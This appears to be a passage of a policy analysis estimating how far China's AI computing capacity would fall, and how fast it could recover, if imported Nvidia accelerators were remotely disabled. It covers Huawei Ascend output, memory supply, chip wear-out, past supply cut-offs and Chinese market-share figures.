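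DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is harder to judge. Cunningham writes that, according to Reuters, DeepSeek did part of the training for its V4 model on Ascend chips, but neither company has said which part. This matters because post-training is much less demanding than pre-training. Much of post-training is inference, which separate copies of the model can run independently.

The evidence that Ascends can handle post-training is fairly good. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, a cluster of about 1,000 910Cs post-trained DeepSeek's largest model. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) documents a smaller job, in which 128 of the chips adjusted all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash over 800 steps, none of which failed. That job covered at most about 840 million tokens, a tiny fraction of LongCat's 35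 trillion.

DeepSeek may soon provide a better test. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) summarizes a Chinese press report that the company plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascends. DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train R2 on them failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and Epoch reports that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Companies with a choice still seem to prefer Nvidia for their most important training runs. Domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July, but Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). This is evidence that Ascend chips are worse, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show what the same companies could do if they had nothing else.

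### A training run the size of Kimi K3's

Kimi K3 is a stronger model than LongCat, so it is a more demanding test. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion, as for LongCat, and estimated that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The table gives his estimates of how long such a run would take. The last row extends them to a cluster the size of China Telecom's, since he rates the 910C and the 950DT about equally for training.

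| Cluster | Time for a K3-sized run |
|---|---|
| 50,000 GB300s | about 5 days |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days (range 33 to 146) |
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 days |
| 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | about 300 days |

If Moonshot actually used twice as much text, all of these times would double. The range for 50,000 chips reflects uncertainty about efficiency and failures, but not about the amount of text.

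The final training run may also account for a fifth or less of the computing needed to develop a model, once experiments and post-training are included. With 50,000 950DTs, the whole programme would take at least 245 days of computing. A rival with 50,000 GB300s could do the same computing in 25 days and use the rest of the year to try other ideas.

Cunningham concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for much of a year, could support a programme of this size. That equals 25,000 to 50,000 H100e, or 3 to 6 percent of China's domestic stock by ChinaTalk's count. A government could probably find that much computing power after a revocation, but it would need chips of one type in a single cluster with fast links. Many of the existing chips are in smaller clusters already serving users.

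Larger runs would soon become impractical. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order, would occupy 50,000 950DTs for about 200 days. A state with a fixed cluster could therefore keep building good models while falling further behind the best.

### The cost of moving to Huawei's software

Programs for Nvidia's chips usually depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Both include libraries of kernels, which are short programs tailored to the chip that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. A model can run on another company's chip only if that chip has a kernel for every operation the model uses, and it runs fast only if engineers have tuned those kernels.

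Huawei first released CANN in 2018, but Epoch considers it years behind CUDA. The choice of inference software alone can change a chip's speed more than tenfold, according to Epoch, so poor software could easily reduce a state's AI capability more than weak hardware does.

DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the Ascend 910C cannot process directly, so it has had to convert the models to 8-bit integers to run them on that chip. The newer Ascend 950 can process FP8 directly.

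Much of this work is already done for inference. Meituan provides software for running LongCat on Nvidia or domestic chips, and DeepSeek adapted V4 for Ascends before releasing it. DeepSeek also has a method for hiding the delay caused by traffic between chips. It tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, although the version it published is for CUDA. A state that had lost its Nvidia chips could start running such models as soon as it had enough Ascends.

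Moving a training system takes longer. China Telecom's engineers began with a common method, splitting the model's layers into four stages that each ran on a separate group of chips. Later stages had to wait for earlier ones, which in theory left the chips idle 27 percent of the time. Each training step took 36.4 seconds on 1,024 accelerators with very long texts.

The engineers removed the stages and spread each layer's weights over many chips, keeping the most frequent exchanges on the fastest links. That cut a step to 31.8 seconds. Groups of chips were repeating the same calculation when updating the weights, so the engineers assigned it to one chip in each group, which cut the time to 28.9 seconds. They then did another part of the calculation earlier to free memory sooner, which cut it to 24.5 seconds. With all these changes, the same chips did almost 50 percent more work per hour.

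The gain shows how much speed a state could lose at first if its engineers had little experience with Ascends. It does not measure the gap between CANN and CUDA, because some of these changes would help on Nvidia chips too. China now has many engineers with Ascend experience, and Huawei is sharing its own. In September it released the code it uses to train and post-train its openPangu-2.0 model, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

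### Models designed for weaker chips

Developers can also change the model to suit the chip. The 910C is good at multiplying large tables of numbers, but its memory is relatively slow, and each layer of a model adds smaller operations that the chip handles less well. China Telecom therefore gave its model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which kept the total number of weights about the same and made training about 10 percent faster.

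Meituan used 135 billion of LongCat's weights to store common sequences of tokens, so that the chips could look them up and do less calculation. It also made the model process only part of a long text at each step. To make such choices, a model's designers have to know which chips they will use. After a revocation, a company that had designed its next model for Blackwells would have to either redesign it before starting or accept a slow run on Ascends.

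Redesigning a model cannot fully make up for missing chips. The Chinese company MiniMax made its M4 model 55 times more efficient in two months, according to its founder, Yan Junjie, partly by having it calculate with only about 0.2 percent of the data. Yan still gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

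### Using different makers' chips together

The total for China's domestic chips overstates how much computing power China could use for a single training run. About 204,000 of the 904,000 H100e come from companies other than Huawei, such as Alibaba and Cambricon. Their chips use different software, number formats and links between chips, and Cunningham found little public evidence of anyone training one model across several makers' chips. Even if the software were compatible, the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones at every step.

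Giving different makers' chips separate jobs is much easier than splitting one job among them, and several Chinese software platforms already assign jobs this way. Cambricon chips could run small experiments, test finished models or answer users' questions, leaving large groups of identical Ascends free for the main training run. Post-training can also use two kinds of chip, since one group can generate trial answers while another updates the weights. China Telecom already uses separate groups of accelerators in this way.

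If a revocation missed some Nvidia chips, a state could keep more of its capability by moving its users to Ascends and saving the remaining Blackwells for training, as long as it had enough Blackwells in one place. A Blackwell does the work of three to five Ascends in inference but eight to ten in training.

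## How fast lost computing power could be rebuilt

If every imported chip in China stopped working, the country would lose 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e, depending on which estimate of smuggling is right. The time needed to replace them depends on how fast Chinese factories make new chips and how fast the surviving ones wear out:

recovery time = loss ÷ (yearly additions − yearly failures)

A state that lost 1 million H100e, made 600,000 a year and had 100,000 a year fail for good would need two years.

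In China, most of the new computing power would come from Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

### The memory in Huawei's chips

Epoch reached that figure by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source. The last column divides the total according to each chip's rated speed.

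| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide about a seventh of the computing power. HBM is much harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to stack several memory chips and connect them vertically, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers had a 90 percent chance of being good, 43 percent of the stacks would work.

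China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is still learning to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people familiar with the company's plans, who said that only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E meets specifications. The South Korean market leader, SK Hynix, has a yield of about 70 percent for HBM3E, the generation that brings in most of the world's HBM revenue. In tests, CXMT's version performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. That should be good enough for Huawei's 950DT chip, but CXMT has little of it to sell.

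Processors are easier to supply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM, but only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. (The lead author is Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.)

They were right about HBM but underestimated Huawei's total output. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then designed the 950PR around such memory, which CXMT could already make in large quantities. The 950PR now makes up half of Huawei's chips. This supports Jensen Huang's view that Chinese engineers will find ways around shortages, although models generate answers slowly on the 950PR.

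Epoch's figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. At four stacks per chip, 240,000 950DTs need almost a million working stacks. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. But on 25 November, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source.

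### Stockpiles and smuggling

Chinese companies acquired about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, mostly before American controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. A 910C takes eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

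Huawei also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Each 910C chip needs two. Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by about June 2026 and the foreign memory by the end of 2025. The memory has lasted longer, partly because Huawei used smuggled memory in place of some of its stockpile, but Epoch expects Huawei to use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026.

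Huawei no longer has TSMC's dies, so it depends on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which wastes more silicon than TSMC. Epoch thinks this is why Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to 400 in the 950, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If 70 percent of small phone processors (137 square millimetres) were usable, the same density of defects would leave about 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies usable and 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre ones.

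A government worried about revocation would do better to build imported memory into chips at once, as Huawei did, than to keep it in reserve, because no foreign government can revoke a Huawei chip and the state can use it in the meantime. The 904,000 H100e that China would keep therefore already include the benefit of its memory stockpile, and Huawei can't use the same memory again to replace lost computing power.

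Smuggling can continue, but it is expensive. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing a report by The Information, describes one route into China. American rules ban the export of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on its own, but whether a finished chip can be exported depends on its processor. One smuggler therefore designs processors too weak for data-centre use and has foreign companies attach Samsung and SK Hynix HBM to them. Couriers carry the chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp along the way.

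A Shenzhen broker said that a unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost $16,000, while Epoch assumes about $20,000 for the whole chip. A government replacing lost chips might still pay this, which would come to about $1.3 billion for the memory in 80,000 950DTs. The report quoting the broker relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it is harder to estimate how much memory smugglers could deliver.

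Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, is due in early 2027 and will need even more memory, 288 gigabytes, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Huawei has told some customers that it will rely largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory and, according to Stan, has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The 960DT should do about twice as much arithmetic as a 950DT, but the version of the 950DT that Epoch expects Huawei to ship this year needs only 96 gigabytes. After a revocation, Huawei could get about 50 percent more arithmetic from the same amount of memory by continuing to make that version.

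### One year or two

The table shows how long Huawei would take to replace 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e from different supplies of memory, before any failures.

| Memory available | H100e a year | Time to replace the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Huawei has in 2026 | 880,000 | 12 to 15 months |
| The same, without the stockpile | 540,000 | 20 to 24 months |
| Chinese-made memory only | 500,000 | 22 to 26 months |
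| Non-HBM memory only | 380,000 | 28 to 35 months |

These times assume that output stays at its 2026 rate, that the 950PR's memory is made in China, that the new chips reach their rated speed, and that Huawei uses all of them to replace lost computing power. Output from other Chinese chipmakers could shorten the time in the first row to 10 to 12 months. But that estimate depends on a stockpile that is nearly gone, so a revocation in 2027 would leave China closer to the two-year estimates unless CXMT made much more HBM.

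CXMT may well do so. Epoch's estimate for 2026 is low partly because CXMT planned to open most of its HBM capacity late in the year, and partly because a wafer takes about five months to become a finished Ascend. Together, these delays cut the estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. If CXMT ran at its planned year-end capacity for a full year, Chinese HBM could support roughly 480,000 H100e of 950DTs. Adding the 950PRs would bring the recovery time back to 13 to 15 months. The lack of volume production that Downing describes suggests that CXMT is behind schedule.

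The government could also try to speed up production by ordering CXMT to make less memory for phones and computers and more for accelerators. CXMT was due to use only about 9 percent of its wafers for HBM in 2026. The switch would require extra equipment for making the vertical connections, and because of the five-month lag it would not help in the first few months of the shortage. Raising the share of usable HBM from 25 to 70 percent would nearly triple output from the same wafers, but the government could not achieve this by order.

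Inference would take longer to restore than these figures suggest, because many of China's imported chips are H20s, which are much better at reading memory than at arithmetic. All the Ascends that Huawei makes in 2026 can together read about 3.9 million terabytes per second, compared with 6 million for China's H20s. At the full 2026 production rate, Huawei would need about 19 months to match the H20s alone, or almost three years with only Chinese-made memory.

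A state that rebuilds all the computing power it lost still has less than it would have had without the loss, because the new chips would have added to the old ones. Suppose China had 1.8 million H100e, lost 0.9 million and made 0.9 million over the next year. It would be back to 1.8 million, but without the revocation it would have had 2.7 million. It would stay 0.9 million short until the revoked chips would have worn out anyway. If factories doubled their output, the same shortfall would equal six months of production instead of a year, so the delay would be shorter.

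### How quickly the remaining chips wear out

Some widely quoted figures suggest that the remaining chips would fail quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported an unnamed Google architect's view that heavily used accelerators last one to three years. It also derived a yearly failure rate of about 9 percent from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, where faults in the processors and their memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days.

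An interruption does not always mean that a chip has failed permanently, however. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where engineers fixed 22.7 percent of failures just by restarting on the same hardware. In a smaller study on 256 processors, the share was 73 percent. Many of the other failures can be fixed with a reset or a repair, without a new chip.

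Newer data also give a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 processors that had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Faults in the processors or their memory caused just under a third of these interruptions. With eight processors per server, that is about 3 percent of processors a year, again counting interruptions.

Older machines have lasted well. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* cites the Titan supercomputer as the best evidence. More than 95 percent of the processors in Titan's best-cooled positions still worked after three years. After six years, survival ranged from above 90 percent in the coolest of those positions to just over 60 percent in the warmest. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

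Modern accelerators may fail more often than Titan's processors did, because they use more power and have a different kind of memory. One production study cited in *Leto* found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip on H100s as on A100s. Most of these figures are also for Nvidia's chips, but after a complete revocation China would be running mainly Ascends, whose long-term failure rate is less well documented.

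If 3 percent of the remaining 904,000 H100e failed permanently each year, China would lose about 27,000 H100e a year, which would hardly affect the recovery time. At 9 percent, it would lose about 81,000 a year. That would add about a month to the fastest recovery, but four or five months to a recovery using only Chinese-made memory, because replacing failed chips would take up a larger share of the smaller output.

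Repairs would matter more to the state's daily capacity. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators where repairs were slow mainly because of the outside vendor's servicing schedule. Repaired machines are also more likely to fail again, and *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports keeping them out of large training runs for that reason. A state short of chips could still use these machines for inference.

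Huawei could still service its own chips after a revocation. Any Nvidia chips that the revocation had missed would lose vendor support, but Chinese companies already repair Nvidia chips without Nvidia's help. About a dozen did so in July 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, a small fraction of the price of an H100. Another could handle 200 a month.

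If all twelve companies had worked at the larger firm's rate, they could have repaired 72,000 chips a year. Industry sources said an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, the 378,000 smuggled chips in ChinaTalk's estimate would need roughly 76,000 to 189,000 repairs a year. The repair trade would have had to grow to keep them all running, but it had expanded rapidly since late 2024 and may be much larger now.

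Spare parts would be less of a problem. Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found Chinese repair shops salvaging components from the dead circuit boards of banned processors. A revocation that stopped some Nvidia chips but missed others would give these shops many more boards to strip. New parts would not restore a revoked chip's permission to run, but engineers skilled at modifying boards by hand might help with the physical attacks on licensing that Petrie thought possible.

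### Getting more from the remaining chips

Better software could restore some capability before any new chips arrived. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. A state that had lost its imports could not count on the full decline, because part of it comes from newer chips that the state could no longer buy.

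A rough calculation gives an upper limit on software's contribution. Nvidia says its new Rubin chips do 5.4 times as much work per unit of electricity as Blackwells, which came out about two years earlier. That is about a 2.3-fold improvement a year. If hardware cut costs at the same rate, a factor of 5.6 would remain for everything else. With Jensen Huang's figure of 25 percent a year for hardware, the remaining factor would be about 10. Both factors also include lower profit margins and cheaper electricity, so software's share is smaller.

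This estimate cautiously assumes that software improves threefold a year, the slow end of the range Barnett reports for algorithms. Losing all its imported chips would roughly halve China's onshore computing power, so the remaining chips would have to become about twice as productive to do the same work. Software improvements alone would make up the loss in less than eight months, and adding 500,000 H100e of new Ascends a year would shorten that to a little over five months.

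Huawei's Ascend chips may have more room for improvement than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch expects the software to improve as more Chinese laboratories use it and expose its faults, and a revocation would force nearly all of them to use it. But switching to a better program gives its largest gain only once, so such gains cannot continue at the same rate every year.

Having fewer chips for experiments would also slow the search for better methods, as Feith argued. Some methods that rivals publish would depend on features that older chips lack, such as 4-bit arithmetic.

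A state that recovered last year's capability would still be short of computing power, because demand would have grown in the meantime. If Corvino is right that worldwide token use is growing fivefold a year, demand would grow faster than a threefold improvement in software could offset.

### Recovering while rivals move ahead

The whole loss is small by worldwide standards. Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100e in 2026, or about 440,000 a week. Nvidia would need two to three weeks to make everything China would lose, while Huawei would need at least a year.

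This is also why future supply may matter more than the chips a state already has. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is larger than the roughly 20 million H100e that all the leading chip designers had sold by the beginning of the year. China had about 1.8 million H100e onshore, or about 9 percent of those 20 million. If it imported nothing in 2026 and added only Huawei's new chips, its share of the old stock plus Nvidia's and Huawei's new output would fall to about 6 percent, even without a revocation. If it had also lost all its imported chips at the start of the year, it would have rebuilt its stock to almost 1.8 million H100e, but its share would be about 4 percent.

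Slow growth in China's supply would cause more of that decline than the revocation would. A supplier could set China back further by denying it new chips for several years than by stopping its old ones once. ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers brought 312,000 H100e into China in 2025. Losing three years of imports at that rate would reduce China's computing power by about as much as losing every imported chip it had at the start of 2026. A licensing system that covered all new chips could both deny China new chips and stop old ones.

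Epoch expects Nvidia to make the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100 chips a year by 2028, while Huawei would make about 1 million using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei also had smuggled HBM amounting to ten times the Chinese supply, its output would rise to about 11 million. Epoch considers that much smuggling implausible, since the memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a price far below today's. Nvidia's output is an imperfect measure of what China's rivals have, because Nvidia sells to many countries and its customers do not act together, but even a fraction of that output would be enough to leave China behind.

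More memory would not close the gap because Nvidia's chips are also improving faster. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's. Epoch expects the memory ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but the arithmetic ratio to rise to 9. Multiplying the two ratios gives a gap in computing power of nearly 200 times in 2026 and nearly 100 times in 2028.

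The gap is smaller for inference. Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028, measured by how fast the chips read memory.

Under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory production, Epoch calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips in 2030. At that rate, Huawei could replace all the computing power that a revocation in 2026 would have taken away in about a month, but its yearly output would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

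## What happened when chip supplies were cut off before

No government has publicly revoked accelerators that another country was using. The closest precedents are cases where a company or country could no longer buy new chips. These are a good guide to how people make up for the missing chips and how long that takes, but a poor guide to the first weeks after a revocation, because the chips already installed kept running in every case.

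### Huawei after 2020

Huawei used to design its own phone processors and have TSMC make them. The United States put the company on a trade blacklist in May 2019, but it could still buy many chips made outside America, and it designed replacements for others. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, describes how Washington closed those routes. In May 2020 it barred foreign factories that used American technology from making chips Huawei had designed. In August it extended the ban to all chips sold to Huawei that were made with that technology.

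Huawei lost most of its phone business. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, and in early 2023 it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million that year. Its network-equipment business kept going with chips Huawei had stockpiled before the cutoff. To make the stockpile last, Huawei sold its Intel-based server business and most of its consumer phone business, which became a separate company, Honor.

Huawei's annual reports show revenue falling from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, a drop of 28.5 percent. Some of the drop came from selling Honor, though Huawei would hardly have sold it without the ban. Revenue was 642 billion yuan in 2022, 704 billion in 2023 and 862 billion in 2024, still 3 percent below its peak.

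In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China by SMIC. (These figures are labels for manufacturing generations, and newer generations have smaller numbers.) Huawei had first sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor in 2018, so three years after its supply was cut off, it was back to the manufacturing generation it had used five years earlier.

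Huawei and SMIC needed a lot of foreign help to make the phone and its 7-nanometre processor. According to CSIS, Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs. SMIC used American machines. It had bought many of them legally, because the rules restricted only equipment "uniquely required" for the newest chips, and most machines can also make older ones. Huawei probably designed the processor with pirated American software, and the phone's memory came from SK Hynix, which said it had stopped dealing with Huawei. SMIC also had a head start, having worked on this version of its process since early 2020.

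Huawei's experience supports the view that a determined buyer eventually finds other ways to get chips after a cut-off. However, Huawei had 15 months to stockpile between its blacklisting and the final ban, which a state facing a sudden revocation would not have. Huawei also had to wait for SMIC to master a new process, but China now has factories producing Ascend chips, so a recovery in one or two years is more plausible than Huawei's three years alone would suggest.

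### Russia after 2022

Russia had no domestic foundry comparable to SMIC. TSMC made Russia's Elbrus and Baikal processors, but stopped after the United States and its allies restricted chip exports in response to the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Nvidia suspended sales to Russia in March and shut down its Russian operations in October. Server makers such as Dell and HPE also left, and stopped providing repairs and spare parts there.

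Russian companies kept developing AI on the chips they already had. The internet company Yandex had built three supercomputers in 2021 with about 3,800 Nvidia A100s in total, and the state-controlled bank Sberbank also had Nvidia machines. Sberbank launched a chatbot, GigaChat, in April 2023, and Yandex followed with YandexGPT a month later. If Nvidia could have disabled the A100s remotely, both companies would have struggled to train anything comparable.

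Russia got new chips through third countries. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. Each server can hold eight of Nvidia's or AMD's best accelerators. If all the servers were full, this route brought in almost 8,900 chips, more than twice as many as in Yandex's supercomputers, and each was about three times as fast as one of Yandex's.

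So Russia could import a useful number of accelerators two years after the cut-off, but not enough to compete with the leaders. Nvidia now produces the equivalent of 8,900 H100s in less than four hours. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that these processors were the hardest kind of hardware for Russia to replace. At the end of 2024, Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. Licences tied to location checks would have made the Indian route far less useful.

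### The H20 halt of April 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and sales stopped. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of revenue in the following quarter. The American halt lasted only about three months, until Washington agreed in July to let sales resume.

Chinese companies had bought heavily before the halt. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites figures from the market research firm IDC that imply Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million accelerators in China in the first half of 2025, even though the halt covered almost half of that period. The companies also kept every H20 they had installed.

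Smugglers filled some of the gap, bringing at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips into China in the three months after the halt, according to a Financial Times investigation that July. The most popular was the B200, which dealers sold in eight-chip servers for roughly $60,000 a chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 B200s, or 42,000 H100e. An H20 cost $12,000 to $15,000, so the $8 billion of lost sales would have bought 530,000 to 670,000 of them, or 80,000 to 100,000 H100e. On these rough figures, smuggling replaced about half of the lost arithmetic capacity but only about a twentieth of the lost memory speed, so it helped training much more than inference.

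The halt was probably not the only reason for the smuggling. Chinese buyers wanted B200s because they were far better than any chip they could buy legally, and they would have wanted them even if the H20 had stayed available. The effect of legal sales on smuggling was clearer in 2023, when Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good as the A100 and H100. There was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling then, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which cites The Information.

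### China turns away from Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had revealed that remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and nobody has publicly shown that they do. Chinese officials nevertheless discouraged companies from buying H20s, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

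The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent. By May 2026 the US had licensed about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. But the Chinese government insisted on approving each purchase, and in mid-July an American trade official told Congress that very few chips had shipped.

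The first real deliveries of Nvidia H200s came in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Each company's American licence allowed up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of the chips kept in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Later that month Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She did not explain why (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, AsiaOne, 2026). At about $30,000 a chip,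 those sales would be 80,000 chips.

### Is Nvidia's share 34 percent or 8 percent?

Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share of the Chinese market vary widely. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's T-Head had 7 percent of the market and Cambricon 5 percent. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expected all foreign suppliers together to have 21 percent for the year. The lowest forecast is from the brokerage Bernstein, and *The Great Decoupling* (Park, 2026) cites it second-hand.

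| Source | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Accelerators shipped, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28% |
| TrendForce | AI servers, forecast for 2026 | All foreign suppliers 21% |
| Bernstein | AI chips, forecast for 2026 | Nvidia 8%, Huawei about 50% |
| Jensen Huang | Remark to investors, 2026 | Nvidia zero |

A collapse in Nvidia's sales in the second half could explain only part of the difference. IDC's figures imply a total market of about 2 million chips in six months. If Nvidia had shipped nothing after June and the market had stayed the same size, its share for the whole year would still have been 17 percent. For Nvidia's 678,000 chips to be only 8 percent, Chinese companies would have had to buy 8.5 million chips in the year, more than 6 million of them in the second half.

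The forecasts and IDC's count must therefore be measuring different things. Hardly any licensed H200s had reached China by July, so most of Nvidia's 678,000 chips must have been something else, perhaps cheaper cards that needed no licence, leftover H20s or smuggled chips. IDC did not say which products it had counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Cheap cards make up a much larger share of chips than of revenue or computing power, and a count of licensed data-centre accelerators would leave them out. Such differences would also explain how Huang could tell investors that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

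If this is right, Nvidia still sells China many chips but few powerful ones. The lower figures are then a better guide to what a revocation could take away, unless many of IDC's 678,000 chips were smuggled Blackwells.

Nvidia's share by number of chips could soon rise again. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with American export rules. At list price, the order was worth more than $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. These companies clearly still want Nvidia's products, and the move away from Nvidia has come mainly from their government.

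IDC's count also helps check estimates of how fast China could replace lost chips. By that count, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 Ascend chips in the second half of 2026 to reach the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects it to make that year.

### Buying fewer chips that can be revoked

Castro warned in 2024 that kill switches would put off foreign buyers. The H20 summons is the best evidence for this so far. The H20 had no kill switch, but proposals to require such mechanisms gave Beijing a reason to discourage purchases of it. A supplier that did build kill switches into its chips could expect similar resistance, and would sell fewer chips that it could later disable.

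The H200s in Hong Kong are equivalent to 600,000 H100e, about two thirds of all the imported computing power that ChinaTalk counted in China at the start of the year. If they had all been governed chips, a revocation could have affected about 25 percent of China's onshore stock had Beijing let them all in, but less than 3 percent had it let in only 50,000.

In terms of computing power alone, buying revocable chips is better than going without, because refusing a chip deprives a state of as much computing power as losing it would, and does so from the first day. If China had let in all 600,000 H200s and lost them two years later, it would have had two years' use of them and still kept the same other chips.

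Refusing H200s makes sense only if buying them would do harm elsewhere. Companies might use them to build services that the country could not do without, or Huawei might lose the customers and software developers it needs to improve the Ascend. Beijing's reported policy looks designed to avoid both problems. In July The Information wrote that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. Under that policy, revoking access to the H200s would interrupt training runs but leave most public services working.

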